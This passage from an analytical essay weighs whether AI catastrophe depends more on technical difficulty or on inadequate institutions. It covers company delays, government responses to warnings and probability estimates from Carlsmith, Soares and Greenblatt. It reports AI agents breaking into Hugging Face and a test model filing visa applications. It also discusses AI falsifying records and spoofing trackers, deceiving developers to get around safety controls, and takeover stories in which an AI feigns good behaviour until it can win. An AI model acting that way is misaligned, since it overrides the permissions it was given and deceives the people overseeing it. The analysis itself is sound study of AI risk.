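If a careful company would delay a model without any incident 30 percent of the time and a careless one only 3 percent, the same calculation gives 0.91. This makes Anthropic's November delay better evidence of caution. But the delay came after months of public alarm, when looking careful had become useful, so 0.91 is somewhat too high. If a careless company would also have delayed 10 percent of the time under those conditions, the figure falls to 0.75.

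The difference matters even more for takeover. In Cotra's story, Magma has no reason to stop, because Alex behaves well until it can win. A company that pauses only after something goes wrong would therefore never pause in that situation. OpenBrain's staff, by contrast, catch Agent-4 while they can still shut it down. The real incidents of 2026 also came early enough to learn from.

Cotra's "naive safety effort" assumption no longer describes what Anthropic and OpenAI say. Both now treat loss of control as a central danger, and both have made some sacrifices to reduce it. Cotra's "racing forward" assumption, that companies won't stop before their models could defeat humanity, is harder to rule out, because a company can pause for 11 days or six weeks and still build such a model.

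Anthropic and OpenAI look most like OpenBrain at the moment of its decision. They have seen warnings, are willing to give up some time, and worry about the rivals behind them. When acting alone, they have usually given up weeks, with Anthropic's long delay of Mythos the main exception. There is less evidence about their rivals. A forecast that assumes no caution is too pessimistic about these two companies. But a forecast that relies on a leader voluntarily stopping development for several months, with no incident to prompt it and a rival close behind, assumes something neither company has yet done.

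## Whether governments and publics respond to warnings

Even a careful developer may need governments to hold back its rivals. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) rejects the hope, common among people who distrust governments, that a warning shot will prompt them to act. He calls this wishful thinking because the world had just had a warning shot, Covid-19, and had handled it badly. He says the US federal government banned private testing for the virus, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment.

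### What Covid-19 showed

The claim about testing is roughly right. From February 4, 2020, American laboratories needed emergency permission from the FDA to use their own tests, and few could get it quickly. The government's own test kits gave faulty results. The FDA relaxed the rule on February 29. That day, the Surgeon General told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wanted to save them for hospitals, but he also wrote that they wouldn't protect the public. The government reversed this advice five weeks later. Whether federal officials confiscated equipment is in dispute. The governor of Massachusetts said they had taken about three million masks his state had ordered, while the federal emergency agency denied seizing states' supplies.

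Soares doesn't mention the Covid-19 vaccines. The same FDA authorised one on December 11, 2020, three weeks after its makers applied and 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps. The US government had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether they would work.

So the government was slow to stop obstructing other people but quick to pay for something that companies were eager to sell. If it responds to an AI warning in the same way, it may be fairly good at funding alignment research. Restraining developers would be harder, because the companies don't want that.

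In 2020, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, compared the response to Covid-19 with how the world might handle a slow transition to advanced AI, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Some people find such a transition reassuring because they expect the world to learn from earlier problems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the danger is real. Krakovna argued that Covid-19 had offered all three chances and that most institutions had missed them. Lessons from SARS didn't carry over to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments mostly failed to stock up on equipment, though they had at least a month to do so while the virus spread in China. As late as March 2020, many people still dismissed it as no worse than flu.

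One reader replied that most governments had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a fast-spreading virus but would be plenty if there were several years' warning about AI. The reader also expected the causes of misalignment to stay much the same as AI became more powerful, so that people could learn from weaker systems. Another reader pointed out that governments had failed at familiar tasks, such as approving tests, so the novelty of the disease was no excuse. Krakovna later added that Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant partly to avoid cancelling Christmas, but that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron. This gave her some hope that they could improve with practice.

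### A practice run

In early 2021, Soares advised people worried about AI to try to improve policy on biological risks, as a practice run. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more infectious or more deadly. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) reported that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though such research was mostly publicly funded and had only a handful of enthusiasts, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. He thought that if governments couldn't agree to ban the research after a pandemic that killed millions, they had little chance with AI.

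In May 2025, Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and to suspend it elsewhere until they had a new policy. This counts against the claim that governments did nothing, but the order took five years and covers only one country's public money, whereas Soares had asked about global bans. Another president could also cancel it.

Several readers thought Soares was drawing too much from one case. They mentioned the repairs to computers before the year 2000, the response to the September 11 attacks, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One listed conditions that make a strong response more likely: the danger threatens the decision-makers themselves, the harm comes suddenly, and officials already have a remedy. A defender of Soares answered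 that AI is harder than any of these problems, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

A reader with policy experience said that activists normally expect a major reform to take 6 to 10 years, with many failures along the way. Most of that work happens before the event that finally gets a law passed. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* makes the same point about individuals. Its author saw ChatGPT as a warning because she had spent years working out what a talking computer would mean. The essay compares this preparation to a long line of dominoes that the event only had to tip over.

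### The ozone treaty

The ozone treaty is the best-known success in acting on a warning. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required countries to halve their use of CFCs, and a few years later they agreed to stop almost completely. Every country has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

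Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the ozone hole, so they didn't need proof. But they had a picture of the damage, and people understood skin cancer. There is nothing like this yet for AI. A break-in by AI agents shows that they can do harm, but most people can't easily see how that could lead to extinction.

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Similarly, only a handful of companies can train the most capable AI models, and they depend on very few makers of advanced chips. However, each generation of algorithms lets developers do the same work with less computing power, so the number of companies able to train such models could grow.

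DuPont had fought regulation of CFCs for years, but by 1986 it supported international limits, partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Refrigerators cool just as well with a different gas. The equivalent for AI would be an aligned system that costs about the same and works about as well as an unaligned one, but nobody knows how to build one that stays aligned at superhuman ability. Technical research would do most to make a treaty easier by solving this problem.

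The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined. Violations can also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell again. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace. Inspectors could look for the many chips and the large amount of electricity it needs, but a large data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers.

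### From the Baruch Plan to arms control

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production. Under his plan, no country could veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and wouldn't accept intrusive inspections. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949.

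Neither side would go first, and a leading AI developer would have much the same problem. If it stops before inspections are in place, it may lose its lead to a rival that cheats. If it offers to stop only once they are in place, the rival has to accept inspectors while the developer is still ahead.

Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, and seventeen years after the Baruch Plan, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis is probably the best example of a warning that worked. The test ban had been in preparation since 1958, when diplomats began negotiating over tests. It left out underground tests, mainly because neither side could reliably distinguish them from earthquakes without inspections that Moscow rejected. Later agreements also depended on what each side could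 check. Once satellites could count missile silos, the superpowers limited missiles, and from 1987 they let inspectors visit each other's bases.

Efforts to control nuclear weapons have been only partly successful. The number of warheads rose to roughly 70,000 by the mid-1980s before falling, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. But nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them by the 1970s.

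A reader commenting on Soares's essay quotes Yudkowsky on why nuclear weapons were easier to control than AI. He says that uranium isn't available everywhere, enriching it took advanced machinery, and the few great powers didn't want others to have the bomb. Bombs also don't make money. He imagines a bomb that produces "streams of gold" but sets fire to the atmosphere if its owner turns it up past a point that nobody can predict. He would be more cheerful about AI if greater capability brought no more wealth, if progress depended only on hardware, and if the dangerous button were clearly labeled.

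### Governments after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and other unauthorised intrusions by AI came to light over the following months. The table shows what some governments had in place by December.

| Measure | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Six American companies | Signed September 29, 2026, with first deadlines on December 31 |
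| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Political agreement only | The two governments | Announced September 25–26, 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes | Companies that supply these models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring | Yes | Suppliers and users of the systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
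| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Yes | Developers of the largest models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Large developers of the most capable models | January 1, 2027 |

Legislators had passed the EU, California and New York laws before the attack on Hugging Face. The two measures that followed the attack aren't binding.

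Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed an AI accord with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Under the accord, an internal team checks these controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The signers say that "it may make sense" to make these steps law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single method of testing. An executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows.

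*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms of the September text as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That seems fair, but the White House followed up. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their models. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this was prompted by an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force's leaders said they wouldn't tolerate late notification, and that one of them would build an early-warning system for incidents. The task force then gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI, but didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

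On December 3 the task force and the six companies set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies promised to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. They also promised to monitor alignment in "critical areas", but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 pointed out in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody had finished defining them.

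The agreement with China is looser still. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which promise talks on risks and benefits, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Before Trump's November visit to Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement. In Shenzhen Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The incident channel resembles the US-Soviet hotline of 1963, which didn't limit any weapons but shortly preceded a treaty that limited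 nuclear tests.

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order a company to withdraw one from the European market, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the EU also postponed its requirements for high-risk uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the postponement took effect on July 27, 11 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Lawmakers had negotiated it earlier, so it wasn't a response to the attack, but they didn't halt it afterward.

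California requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York will give companies 72 hours to report. Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it injures or kills someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls also counts, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law could therefore miss many warning shots that hurt nobody. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but it had not been enacted as of July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

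The incidents themselves may have been poor warnings. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* says a good one would show that an AI has impressive abilities and is clearly misaligned, for example by subverting security measures in a way that only an escape attempt could explain. The Hugging Face attack showed impressive abilities, but an agent that carries on because its peers are doing so doesn't look much like one with a plan to escape. Officials could reasonably treat the attack as a security problem, and the accord's promise about hacking suggests that they largely did.

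A warning can also make AI more attractive to governments. A government that sees AI agents break into a well-defended company may conclude that it needs such agents before its enemies get them.

### What the public wanted beforehand

Many Americans were already worried about AI before the events of 2026. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, and 10 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, then hardly changed.

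In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, and developing AI quickly even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Some of those who chose the rules may have been thinking of data security rather than catastrophe, and the question didn't say how much slower development would be.

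These answers suggest that public indifference doesn't explain the weak federal response. But people can want a rule without basing their vote on it. Pandemic preparedness was not unpopular after Covid-19, yet Congress dropped about $30 billion for it from a spending bill, which one of Soares's readers blamed on a lack of grassroots pressure. Some politicians are now trying to create that pressure for AI. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said it couldn't wait until 2027.

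### How much would have been enough

The US government took 75 days to get from Hugging Face's disclosure to a signed accord, about as long as most governments took to act on Covid-19 and far less than the ozone or nuclear treaties took. It moved this fast partly because it asked for little. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised two weeks earlier to admit outside evaluators.

Whether this was fast enough depends on how soon the next danger arrives. Amodei estimated in September that a swarm of agents could take over the internet from around mid-March 2027. The companies' minimum standards are due six weeks before then, and the task force's 120 days end four weeks before. If he is right, there will be almost no time to write and enforce a law.

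Yudkowsky's definition of adequacy requires stating a benefit and the sacrifice needed to get it. For the 2026 incidents, a reasonable benefit would be that no developer, however reckless, could train agents capable of breaking into other people's computers until an outsider had checked that the agents couldn't escape. The sacrifice seems small, since OpenAI found and repaired many of its weaknesses in an 11-day pause. An adequate government would require this check before training, choose the inspectors itself, and have the power to stop a company that failed.

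None of the measures in the table does all of this. Under the accord, companies hire their own auditors, and nobody can penalise them for ignoring the results. California and New York can punish a company for failing to report, but their laws don't require it to get permission before it trains a model. The European Commission can take a model off the European market, but it can't easily stop an American company from training one in the United States. Taking a model off the market also can't prevent damage done before its release, as happened with OpenAI's agents.

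A government that met this standard would still have dealt only with failures like those of 2026. Inspectors who test whether agents can escape might not catch an AI that is hiding its goals and waiting. Governments could therefore make good use of their warnings, contrary to Soares's view, and still act too late, as he predicts.

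## How difficulty and competence combine in estimates of catastrophe

Whether a government responds in time depends on how quickly it acts and how hard alignment is, so anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to assume something about both. The more sensibly people make decisions, and the less they compete, the harder alignment has to be for their efforts to fail.

### What each story has to assume

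Soares's story about OpenMind depends very little on human folly. The sharp left turn leaves nobody time to react, so it hardly matters how wise the government is or how close OpenMind's rivals are. But the story does depend on strong technical assumptions, including that the AI can overpower everyone from a weak starting position.

In Critch's Production Web scenario, people lose control over several years and can see it happening. The AI needn't be as capable as in Soares's story, because people have already given it factories and supply chains. To explain why nobody stops, Critch assumes that competition punishes anyone who tries. People who doubt his story ask why shareholders and governments would tolerate the loss of control, while those who doubt Soares's usually question the sudden jump in ability.

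Slow catastrophe scenarios also tend to require more bad decisions. In *AI 2027*, one committee's choice separates the two endings, while in the Production Web, thousands of boards and regulators have to keep choosing badly. Thousands of bad decisions would be much less likely than one if they were made independently, but may be only slightly less likely if the same pressure acts on everyone making them.

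Suppose a society does better than Critch's and repairs every fault it finds. If a shipping company's AI hides late deliveries by altering the records, the company fits trackers to its lorries. When the AI learns to feed the trackers false positions, the company starts phoning customers as well. If repairs like these keep working as AI improves, this society is safe. Disaster would require a harder problem, in which AI eventually becomes better at corrupting every check than people are at inventing new ones.

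An easier problem isn't always safer, though. If no repair ever worked, AI would keep misbehaving while it was still weak, and people might refuse to give it any power. The most dangerous problem may be one of medium difficulty, where repairs work well enough for people to trust AI with more and more, then stop working once it is powerful. This assumes that people would refuse to give power to an AI they couldn't repair, which Soares doubts.

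OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 fits the middling case and an easy problem equally well, since the company resumed training once it had made its repairs. The two cases look the same until the repairs stop working.

Some descriptions of alignment's difficulty include a guess about how competently people will respond. *Different senses of alignment by default* describes a level called "tractable alignment", at which people can avoid catastrophe through some combination of targeted research, plausible new policies, and company employees who care more than usual about safety. Two people who agree on all the technical facts could disagree about whether alignment is tractable in this sense if only one of them thinks a strict law is plausible.

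### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the risk by dividing one argument for catastrophe into six premises. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power. The premises can be roughly divided into technical and social ones, though Carlsmith doesn't sort them this way.

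| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Technical or social? |
|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Mostly technical |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Mostly social |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy | Mostly technical |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | Both |
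| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Both |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | A judgement of value |

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability of the whole argument. In April 2021 Carlsmith put it at about 5 percent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent. He calls the estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective. Some arithmetic shows why it would be. If all six premises were equally likely, the two totals would need

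0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05 and 0.68⁶ ≈ 0.10

Raising the probability of every premise from 61 to 68 percent doubles the combined probability, yet few people could say which of those two numbers better fits their opinion of any one premise.

Premises 4 and 5 involve both grounds for pessimism. Whether a company deploys a misaligned system depends partly on how well the system hides its faults and how many rivals the company has. Whether the damage then spreads depends on how fast AI is improving and how people respond to the first failures. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI could actively work against the people trying to contain it.

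Carlsmith finds climate change a sobering comparison for the social side of AI risk. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem has kept growing, partly because so many countries and companies contribute to it. He also thinks people might do better with AI. Even if systems stole money or seized infrastructure, and the failures got worse each time, people might still manage to contain and correct them.

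A catastrophe of this kind requires both a hard problem and a poor response. Premise 3 would be false if aligned systems were about as easy to build as misaligned ones, and premise 4 would be false if developers refused to deploy any system that might seek power. Either change would bring the overall probability to zero, so someone who reads only that number can't tell whether Carlsmith is more worried about the difficulty of the problem or the quality of the response.

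The estimate also leaves out some disasters caused almost entirely by civilizational inadequacy. Suppose aligning a system takes only three extra months, and a developer skips it to beat a rival. Premise 3 is that aligned systems are *much* harder to build, so it is arguably false here, and the 5 percent doesn't include the resulting disaster. Carlsmith says he is examining one specific worry among many.

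Christiano gave a different kind of figure on the podcast AXRP (2021), where he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. When the host, Daniel Filan, asked whether this assumed that people do fail, Christiano said he had already allowed for the chance of success. He thought the worst possible failure would destroy close to all of the future's value. An expected loss of 15 percent would imply roughly a 15 percent chance of failure if every failure were that bad, or 30 percent if a typical failure destroyed half the value.

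### Soares's list of what must go right

Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong for people to lose control, while Soares, posting as So8res, lists things that must go right for people to survive. Soares puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes from misaligned AI alone above 90 percent. If people cleared every hurdle on his list, he would be fairly optimistic that they would also avoid deliberate misuse.

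Some of Soares's requirements concern the state of the world. There has to be some way of using an early AI that prevents anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading organisation has to know about this use and accept it. That organisation also needs enough time to build the AI and align it. He thinks this very likely means that either nobody else can build such an AI for several years, or everyone who can is cautious and friendly. Governments also have to avoid blunders that stop the project.

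On the technical side, alignment researchers have to help build the AI, not just comment on it from outside. They have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, often without an advanced AI to study. It also helps if many people can work on the problems at once, because hiring more researchers won't save much time if each step has to wait for the one before.

The organisation itself can still fail. Its managers have to tell real alignment solutions from false ones while they are under great pressure and their experts disagree. Staff who notice a warning sign need enough standing to make others listen. The team also has to avoid splitting up or leaking its methods, because a leak could leave it with six months to work on alignment when it might have had three years.

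Whether you list requirements for disaster or requirements for survival has a large effect on the answer. Someone with no strong opinions, who gives even odds to everything, would put the chance of catastrophe at

0.5⁶ ≈ 2 percent

using Carlsmith's six premises, and at

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88 percent

using the three parts of Soares's list. Multiplying several uncertain steps makes the final result look unlikely, whether that result is extinction or survival.

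Soares raises this objection himself. He has warned others against the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone makes an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. He answers that his requirements are correlated, because a world that handles one of them well will probably handle the others well too. To see how much this matters, suppose each of the three parts has a 30 percent chance of going right. If they are independent, the chance that all three go right is

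0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent

If they stand or fall together, it is 30 percent, or 11 times as high.

The truth is presumably somewhere in between. Say there is a 29 percent chance that people turn out to be generally competent about AI. If they are, they meet each requirement 90 percent of the time, and otherwise only 5 percent of the time. Each requirement still has about a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is now

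0.29 × 0.9³ + 0.71 × 0.05³ ≈ 21 percent

Soares says that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence. That isn't quite right in the example, where ten requirements lower the chance of survival to about 10 percent, well below the 29 percent chance of competence, because even competent people make mistakes. His claim holds only if a competent society would meet nearly every requirement. But correlation still makes survival far more likely, since the chance of meeting ten independent requirements at 30 percent each is about six in a million.

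So his estimate rests mainly on his low opinion of humanity's competence, and less on the length of the list. He cites the American response to Covid-19 as evidence. He suspects that many people are more hopeful because they know only one part of the problem. Technical researchers can see that their own field is doing badly but imagine that the policy people are doing well, and the policy people imagine the same about the researchers.

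Soares also accepts that the requirements can partly substitute for one another. For example, a sufficiently good technical solution might work even in a badly run organisation. If so, people could survive without meeting every requirement, which is another reason not to multiply all their probabilities together.

One reader pointed out that Soares's list assumes an early misaligned AI would defeat humanity. Carlsmith makes this a separate premise, which can substantially lower the estimate. If the chance of failing Soares's list is 90 percent, but humanity would lose to a misaligned AI only half the time, the chance of ruin is 45 percent. The same reader objected that an AI could do things nobody wants without causing extinction.

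Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took about 72 hours of playing against itself to surpass what people had learned in 2,500 years. Bensinger admits this doesn't prove the same would happen in physical science, but considers it a strong hint. It is a weaker hint about taking over the world, because the rules of Go never change and a program can play millions of practice games, whereas an AI planning a takeover would have to deal with people and machines it can't simulate so accurately.

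Another reader thought the model left out some ways to survive. A warning shot might set off a huge effort to prevent disaster, or advanced AI might be further away than Soares believed. Soares rejects the first possibility, but the second would give people more time to meet every requirement on the list.

### Risk at different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates the risk of AI takeover separately for different levels of effort to prevent it. *The current bottleneck is political will* describes the least effort, Plan D, as roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. Under Plan A, the most effort, countries slow AI development through a strong, well-enforced international agreement. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and 7 percent under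 Plan A.

He has since become less hopeful about what an agreement would achieve. His figures for the AI 2040 proposal, published in July 2026, are about 19 percent for Plan A and still about 45 percent for Plan D. The share of the risk that Plan A removes has therefore fallen from

(45 − 7) ÷ 45 ≈ 84 percent

to

(45 − 19) ÷ 45 ≈ 58 percent

Much of the 26-point reduction in risk under Plan A comes from technical work that researchers would have time to finish during the slowdown. Some of the remaining 19 points are political risk, since a country might cheat or an agreement might collapse. The two figures therefore don't separate political risk from technical risk.

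These figures also don't include the chance of getting Plan A, which in the AI 2040 scenario depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. If the world has a 10 percent chance of Plan A and otherwise follows Plan D, the overall risk is

0.1 × 19 + 0.9 × 45 ≈ 42 percent

The overall figure is only slightly lower than under Plan D, even though Plan A would more than halve the risk if it were carried out.

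Other forecasts combine difficulty and competence in one number. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez reports that Kokotajlo expects the default path to end in AI takeover and human extinction. She says he gives humanity roughly 25 to 30 percent odds of reaching a better future, one with international agreements, hardware to verify compliance, and democratic decisions about which values superintelligent AI should have.

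Someone could arrive at 28 percent by thinking that countries have a 35 percent chance of making such an agreement and that it would work 80 percent of the time. Someone else could get the same figure by thinking that countries have an 80 percent chance of agreeing, but that researchers would then align the AI only 35 percent of the time. The first person is mainly worried about politics and the second about technical hardness, and it's impossible to tell from the combined figure which is closer to Kokotajlo's view.

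### A worked example

A small table makes it easier to keep the two grounds apart. The probabilities of catastrophe below are invented.

| | Adequate society | Inadequate society |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 2% | 25% |
| Hard problem | 30% | 85% |

"Adequate" here means a fixed level of competence, for example one at which developers give up most of their lead for safety and governments can stop a reckless company. Carlsmith's relative definition wouldn't work in this table, because a society adequate for a hard problem would then avoid disaster by definition.

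Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is hard and, independently, an 80 percent chance that society is inadequate. Each combination's contribution to the total is its own probability times its chance of catastrophe:

- easy and adequate: 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2 percent
- easy and inadequate: 0.5 × 0.8 × 25 = 10 percent
- hard and adequate: 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 3 percent
- hard and inadequate: 0.5 × 0.8 × 85 = 34 percent

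The total is about 47 percent. If society were certain to be adequate, the risk would be halfway between 2 and 30 percent, or 16 percent. If the problem were certain to be easy, the risk would be

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 25 ≈ 20 percent

These totals happen to be close to Greenblatt's, but that doesn't support either set of numbers.

People can reach almost the same total for opposite reasons. Suppose Anna thinks the problem has only a 20 percent chance of being hard but keeps the 80 percent chance that society is inadequate. Ben puts these chances at 50 and 40 percent. Anna's total is 31 percent and Ben's is 32. Anna's estimate would fall to 8 percent if society were adequate, but only to 20 percent if the problem were easy. Ben's would fall to 16 percent with an adequate society and 11 percent with an easy problem. If they compared only their totals, they would think they agreed, even though better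 institutions would lower Anna's estimate more than an easier problem would, and the reverse is true for Ben.

Hardness and inadequacy may not be independent, either. Governments might have to do more to handle a hard problem, so more of them would fall short. Suppose the chance of inadequacy is 95 percent when the problem is hard and 65 percent when it is easy, which still averages 80. The total chance of catastrophe then rises from 47 to 50 percent. But a hard problem might instead cause frightening accidents that make people more careful. If the two figures are swapped, the total falls to 45 percent.

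In this example the correlation changes the answer by only two or three points, far less than in the example based on Soares's list. Correlation matters most when survival requires several unlikely things to all happen. Here an inadequate society with an easy problem still survives three times out of four, so survival depends much less on having both an easy problem and an adequate society.

### How much each cause explains

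The 47 percent risk can't be divided into a share from technical hardness and a share from civilizational inadequacy. Making society adequate removes 31 percentage points and making the problem easy removes 27, which adds up to 58, more than the total risk.

The two reductions overlap because either change would prevent many of the same disasters. A fire needs both a spark and dry wood, so removing either one prevents the whole fire. Similarly, most of the risk in the worked example comes from a hard problem combined with an inadequate society, and fixing either one would remove a large part of that risk.

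The order of the changes affects how much credit each one gets. Improving society first removes 31 points, and then making the problem easy removes another 14. Making the problem easy first removes 27 points, and then improving society removes another 18. Both orders end at 2 percent. One way to divide the credit is to average the two orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives about 25 points to institutions and 20 to technical hardness. The average is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show how much either change would achieve by itself.

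If either cause is nearly enough for catastrophe by itself, fixing both removes more risk than the two separate fixes added together. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent with an easy problem and an inadequate society, and also 80 percent with a hard problem and an adequate society. With the other figures as before, the total chance rises to 74 percent. Making society adequate removes 33 percentage points and making the problem easy removes only 10, but doing both removes 72.

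Catastrophe in Carlsmith's six-premise argument requires both a hard problem and a poor response. In Soares's model, any one of three failures could be enough to cause it: in the world, in the technical work or inside the organisation. Carlsmith and Soares therefore differ over how likely each failure is and also over whether doing one thing well could make up for doing another badly.

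## What an adequate response would look like

Carlsmith and Soares both allow that people might respond well to advanced AI. Their forecasts don't require a detailed description of such a response, but other writers have tried to give one, both for a single AI project and for the whole world.

### An adequate project

In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, Yudkowsky (2022) sets out what he would want from an organisation about to build AGI. He wrote it in 2017, when MIRI thought the most likely route to a good outcome was for one careful project to build AGI first and use it to end the immediate danger. He grades each dimension on a scale that starts at token effort, with "adequate" well above that.

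The project needs trustworthy command, meaning that whoever controls its discoveries, legally and in practice, must understand why AGI is dangerous. A sensible chief executive isn't enough if ignorant investors can overrule her. The leaders and staff also need a commitment to the common good, including enough humility not to act on every idea that seems good to them. Finally, they need an alignment mindset. Everyone on the project should expect alignment to be extremely hard, and the technical lead should be able to invent deep new safety measures and have the authority to insist on them. Such a project would build the least capable AI that could stop the next project from destroying the world.

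Research closure means the project can keep its ideas secret and its researchers don't publish by default. Operational security means outsiders can't steal the code. Even a major government shouldn't be able to steal it quietly without an unusual effort, so Yudkowsky wants background checks for the staff and guarded computers with no outside connection. He wants this much security because he expects the project to have an AGI for at least a year before it can use it safely. During that time a thief could strip out the safeguards, run the AGI at full power and kill everyone. The sixth dimension, resources, is having enough money, talent and computing power to stay about two years ahead of everyone else.

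If a project that screens its staff merges with one that doesn't, the merged project is only as secure as the weaker partner, because it includes unscreened staff. In 2017 MIRI didn't believe that any existing project met all the conditions. Nine years later the leading companies still fall well short on resources, since by Amodei's account the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. The dimensions also conflict, because greater secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check that a project's leaders deserve so much power.

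Yudkowsky later gave up hope that a few good projects would be enough. When asked in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* whether his outlook is so grim mainly because of technical difficulties or coordination problems, he says it's the technical difficulties. Even if a handful of projects cooperated, he says, they couldn't stop an outsider from building a lethal AGI a few months or a couple of years later. He presumably counts this as a technical problem because the cooperating projects won't have an aligned AI capable of stopping the others.

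### Four strategies for governments

If a single project can't respond adequately, governments have to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four broad strategies. The table shows what each involves and what it would depend on.

| Strategy | What governments do | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
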